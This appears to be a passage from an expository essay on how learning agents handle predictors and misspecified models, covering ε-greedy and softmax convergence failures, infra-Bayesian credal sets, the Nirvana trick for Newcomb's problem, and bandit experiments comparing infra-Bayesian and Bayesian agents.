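Some environments prevent convergence. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. The traveller receives 10 if he avoids Death and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a share ε of random choices. Once ε is small, it never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it can't converge to any policy.

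A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a temperature that falls over time. It can learn to mix actions. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which going to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability x, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x and Damascus 10x. The two are equal at x = 2/3, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 6.67. They ran the agent at least 20,000 times per cooling schedule and counted a run as converged if the estimated value of Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, since an agent stuck on Aleppo would earn only 5. The agent converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

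An ε-greedy agent can't reach this mixture either, although the share of rounds it spends in each city may settle. Bell and colleagues prove that all actions that keep a positive share in the long run must be equally good when the agent always takes them. Always choosing Aleppo earns 5 and always choosing Damascus earns 0, so the two can't both keep a positive share. The agent also can't settle on Damascus alone, because exploration would reveal that Aleppo is better. If the shares settle, the agent must therefore choose Aleppo almost every time and earn about 5 per round.

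Even lowering the temperature slowly fails in the Repellor Problem, an environment that Bell and colleagues constructed for the purpose. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and each gets a higher reward when the policy takes the next one more often. Near an even mixture, actions that the policy takes more often than the others also get a bonus. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but a slight preference for one action makes that action more rewarding, so the agent moves further from the even mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent with a falling temperature almost surely never converges in this environment.

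The Repellor Problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues suspect the same failure in a simple game. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses each action with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gains 1 for a win and loses 10 for a defeat. In five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy agents did not appear to settle, and the ε-greedy agents went through longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues could not prove that this continues forever.

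A learner can avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies. If an agent tries one-boxing and two-boxing as policies, each for long enough that the predictor adjusts, it gets average rewards of 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that predict a policy's value from the policy itself, but say it is uncertain whether these are practical. The gradient method for finding performatively optimal policies also compares whole policies, but it needs very many evaluations.

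### Bayesian learning when every hypothesis is wrong

An agent could instead keep a belief over models of the predictor. The usual guarantees for such an agent require a prior with a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true environment some positive probability. The agent's predictions about what happens under its own policy then converge to the truth. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of how learning can fail without this condition. An agent predicts a sequence of coin tosses on the assumption that they are independent and have a fixed bias. With one pseudo-count for each outcome, its probability of heads is

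(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the assumption is false but the prediction settles at a reasonable 1/2. Suppose instead that the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of sixteen heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.67, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. After those tails, the probability is 0.34, and the next 64 tosses are all heads. More data don't help, because each run is longer than all the earlier ones together.

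Misspecification is hard to avoid when the environment contains a predictor of the agent. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher interviewed by Filan (2021), argues that an agent can't have a perfect model of something that perfectly predicts the agent. If it did, it would also have a perfect model of itself, and could use that model to predict its next action and then do the opposite. An agent also has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent.

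A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning may not require such computation. For example, it is hard to compute the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or of the largest group with no connections between them. Yet a learner can find out which of these two sizes a device outputs by testing it once on a large, fully connected network. The output will be large if the device computes the first size and 1 if it computes the second. Someone replied that the example is valid but that such cases are rare and contrived.

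Gelb also describes a bet that a Bayesian agent accepts and should refuse. Two unrelated yes-or-no questions each have the answer "yes" with probability 1/2. A predictor called Omega knows the answers and what the agent would say to each question, and chooses which one to ask. The agent can decline to bet, or it can answer and gain 1.1 if it is right or lose 1 if it is wrong. Whatever the agent believes about how Omega chooses, either "yes" or "no" must seem at least 50% likely to be right, so betting seems to be worth at least 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. But Omega asks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one, so the agent wins only if it would have answered both correctly, which has probability 1/4. The bet is therefore worth 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.475.

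The agent could explain its losses by supposing that its answer influences the truth, but that would be an odd belief about cause and effect. Gelb instead has the agent keep a set of distributions that covers every way Omega might choose. For any pair of answers, betting loses money under some distribution in the set, while declining is always worth 0, so an agent that decides by the worst case declines.

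### Infra-Bayesian beliefs

Infra-Bayesianism develops this idea into a theory of learning and decision-making. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) starts from credal sets, which are closed and convex sets of probability distributions. "Convex" means the set contains every weighted average of its members. For a single event, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

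A credal set can describe one property of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. The corresponding set contains every distribution that satisfies this rule, with no restriction on the other bits. A Bayesian agent that averaged over these distributions would get a single distribution, which also assigns definite probabilities to the other bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn and use the rule without assigning those probabilities.

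Infra-Bayesianism has two ways of combining hypotheses. A weighted mixture averages their values, as a Bayesian agent would. A Knightian union has no weights and counts only the lowest value. The first is the average criterion, which led the shuttle on the icy road to brake late, and the second is the worst-case criterion, which led it to stop. An agent can use both in one belief. For example, the operators could give probabilities to dry and icy mornings but combine hypotheses about the grip on ice in a Knightian union.

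### An update that keeps to the plan

An agent that relies on a credal set alone may abandon a plan that it had good reason to choose if, after a new observation, it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and then considers the worst case again. Appel and Kosoy show this with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails".

- In Copy, the agent receives 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
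- In Reverse Heads, it receives 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent has no probabilities for the two environments, and its policies are deterministic. Saying "tails" after tails is right because it helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse Heads. The table shows the expected reward for each reply to heads, before the toss and after an ordinary Bayesian update.

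| Reply to heads | Before: Copy | Before: Reverse Heads | Before: worst case | After: Copy | After: Reverse Heads | After: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | **0.50** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails". After seeing heads, it has no reason to prefer either reply, because updating on heads discards the reward from the tails branch. That reward is lower in Reverse Heads (0.25) than in Copy (0.50), so the agent had more need to protect itself against Reverse Heads.

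The solution is to replace each distribution μ with a weighted measure that has an offset, (λμ, b). Its value for a reward function f is

λ E[f] + b,

where the average E is over μ. The agent values a policy by the lowest such number in the set. When it makes an observation, it keeps only the part of each measure that agrees with the observation, and adds the expected reward from the ruled-out branches to the offset. In the example, both environments keep a weight of 0.5 for heads, and the offsets become 0.50 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.50 = 1.00 in Copy and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. These are the numbers from before the toss, and the same holds for saying "tails", so the best plan can't change.

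A final step rescales the values so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1. Here it subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5, which gives 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails" and leaves their order unchanged. If the set contains only one distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

An agent that updates this way has to know what it would have done in branches that did not occur. A robust decision process with a rectangular set avoids this requirement by letting the adversary choose a new environment after the toss, but it guarantees a reward of only 0.25 in this example, compared with 0.50 for the agent that updates this way.

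### Ruling out wrong predictions

Maximizing the worst-case payoff does not by itself solve Newcomb's problem. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the contents of the opaque box, one-boxing might earn 0 while two-boxing earns at least 1, so the agent takes both boxes.

Appel and Kosoy add a rule they call the Nirvana trick. The set contains one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward. The agent never observes this reward, because the predictor is always right. But an infinite reward can't be the worst case, so only environments with correct predictions affect the minimum.

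| Action | Full box | Empty box | Worst case | Worst case with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 | 0 | **10** |
| Two-boxing | 11 | 1 | **1** | 1 |

Kosoy told Filan that the infinite reward follows naturally if the theory allows empty sets, which represent contradictions, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in Gelb's series, uses this version of the theory and also applies it to the other puzzles. The resulting agent refuses the blackmailer and pays in counterfactual mugging, in each case following the policy that was best before any observation.

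The original trick works only with deterministic policies, so an agent can randomise only by using a random number generator in its environment. The hypotheses can allow for a generator that is biased or that the predictor can read.

The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts 10 in the larger box only if it expects the player to leave the small box behind on seeing the larger one full. The best policy does this and earns 10. If the predictor instead expects the player to take both, it leaves the larger box empty, so the player never sees it full and can't prove the prediction wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent must therefore allow for this case under every policy, and can guarantee itself only the 1 in the small box.

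Gelb's pseudocausality condition excludes such problems. Roughly, it requires that no policy do worse than the best one only because of what it would do in situations that never arise when it is followed. If the condition holds, an agent that plans well in the infra-Bayesian model also does nearly as well as possible in the actual problem over many rounds. A little noise can be enough to satisfy the condition. If the predictor mistakenly fills the larger box in 1% of the rounds in which it expects two-boxing, the chance that a false prediction goes untested for 500 rounds is less than 1%. Kosoy regards pseudocausality as a way to define which decision problems are fair.

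### The interval bandit

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores a finite set of weighted measures with offsets, calculates the lowest value of each candidate policy, and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. As a check, they gave it a single measure on four problems with two slot machines, or arms, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

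In the next experiment, each arm pays 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. An unknown mechanism resets the probabilities at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower limits, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. Its regret is greatest when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, an average loss of 0.3 per pull. An agent that always pulled arm 1 could lose an average of 0.5 per pull.

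The classical agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of those pairs favour arm 1. But a uniform prior over the allowed range, the most obvious choice, gives the arms average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, so a Bayesian agent with that prior pulls arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the intervals alone don't determine a prior, so someone has to choose one. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this choice.

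The infra-Bayesian agent also never switches to arm 1, however often that arm gives the higher reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But even against an adversary, relatives of the Hedge method from the section on retraining can learn to do nearly as well as the best single arm over many rounds. If arm 1's average reward were 0.7 throughout and arm 2's were 0.4, such a method would recover most of the 0.3 per pull that the infra-Bayesian agent loses.

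### Newcomb's problem in the experiment

Aryal and colleagues then tested Newcomb's problem with predictors of different accuracy, using averages over 1,000 episodes. The agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which agrees with the formula at the start of this section.

The worst-case rule seems to have played no part in this result. The agent received the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. Each policy therefore had a single expected reward, which was also its worst case. If the agent had taken the worst case over the contents of the box, it would have two-boxed at every accuracy. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and included each policy's effect on the prediction. Any agent that maximised expected reward over policies would have made the same choices. The Nirvana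 trick, which the theory relies on, was unnecessary here.

The worst-case rule would matter if the agent knew only that the accuracy lies between 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing would then guarantee 5, its value at an accuracy of 0.5, and two-boxing would guarantee 2, its value at 0.9. Choosing between them by coin toss would earn 5.5 at every accuracy, the best guarantee available. But if the accuracy is 0.9, one-boxing would earn 9. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would one-box.

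### The trap bandit

In the last experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also contains a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000, while a safe world has no trap. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more often, but treats "safe" and "risky" as a Knightian union. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability of either 0.99 or 0.01.

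The reported figures imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance that a pull of the trapped arm sets off the trap. That arm's expected reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm's. The table shows the total expected regret for the infra-Bayesian agent and for greedy Bayesian agents, which always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
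|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, learned which arm gave a reward more often, and then avoided the trapped arm. The Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well. The one with the badly wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm, because a disaster with a 1% chance per pull often takes dozens of pulls to occur. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model from its belief and acts as if that model were true, hardly helped, with a median regret of 595.2 under the wrong prior.

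In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent usually chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls, losing 0.4 each time. It could not discover its mistake because the arm it pulled behaves the same in safe and risky worlds. The shuttle that stopped at every icy crossing had the same problem, but its mistake came from its prior, and better probabilities would have corrected it. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the risky world, so its mistake cannot be corrected this way.

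The prior of 0.01 is also an extreme choice. The better-paying arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays more will pull it only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. With a prior of one half, the Bayesian agent would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one and would have lost about as much reward in safe worlds. The experiment therefore shows that caution helps when disasters are possible, but a Bayesian agent can be cautious too. The Knightian union protects designers who would otherwise have chosen a far too optimistic prior.

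### Single decisions and linear regret

The implementation covers only problems with a single state, a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses, so it cannot represent a shuttle whose braking at one crossing affects its situation at the next. The theory goes further. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the overview of Gelb's series, lists multi-step models, an algorithm for finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps, and regret bounds. Aryal and colleagues say work has begun on an agent for multi-step problems.

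Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds remain linear, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a safe world, 1,000 pulls of the worse arm would lose about 400 in total, and the loss per pull would not shrink over time. They did not test the agent on a predictor whose accuracy it had to learn.
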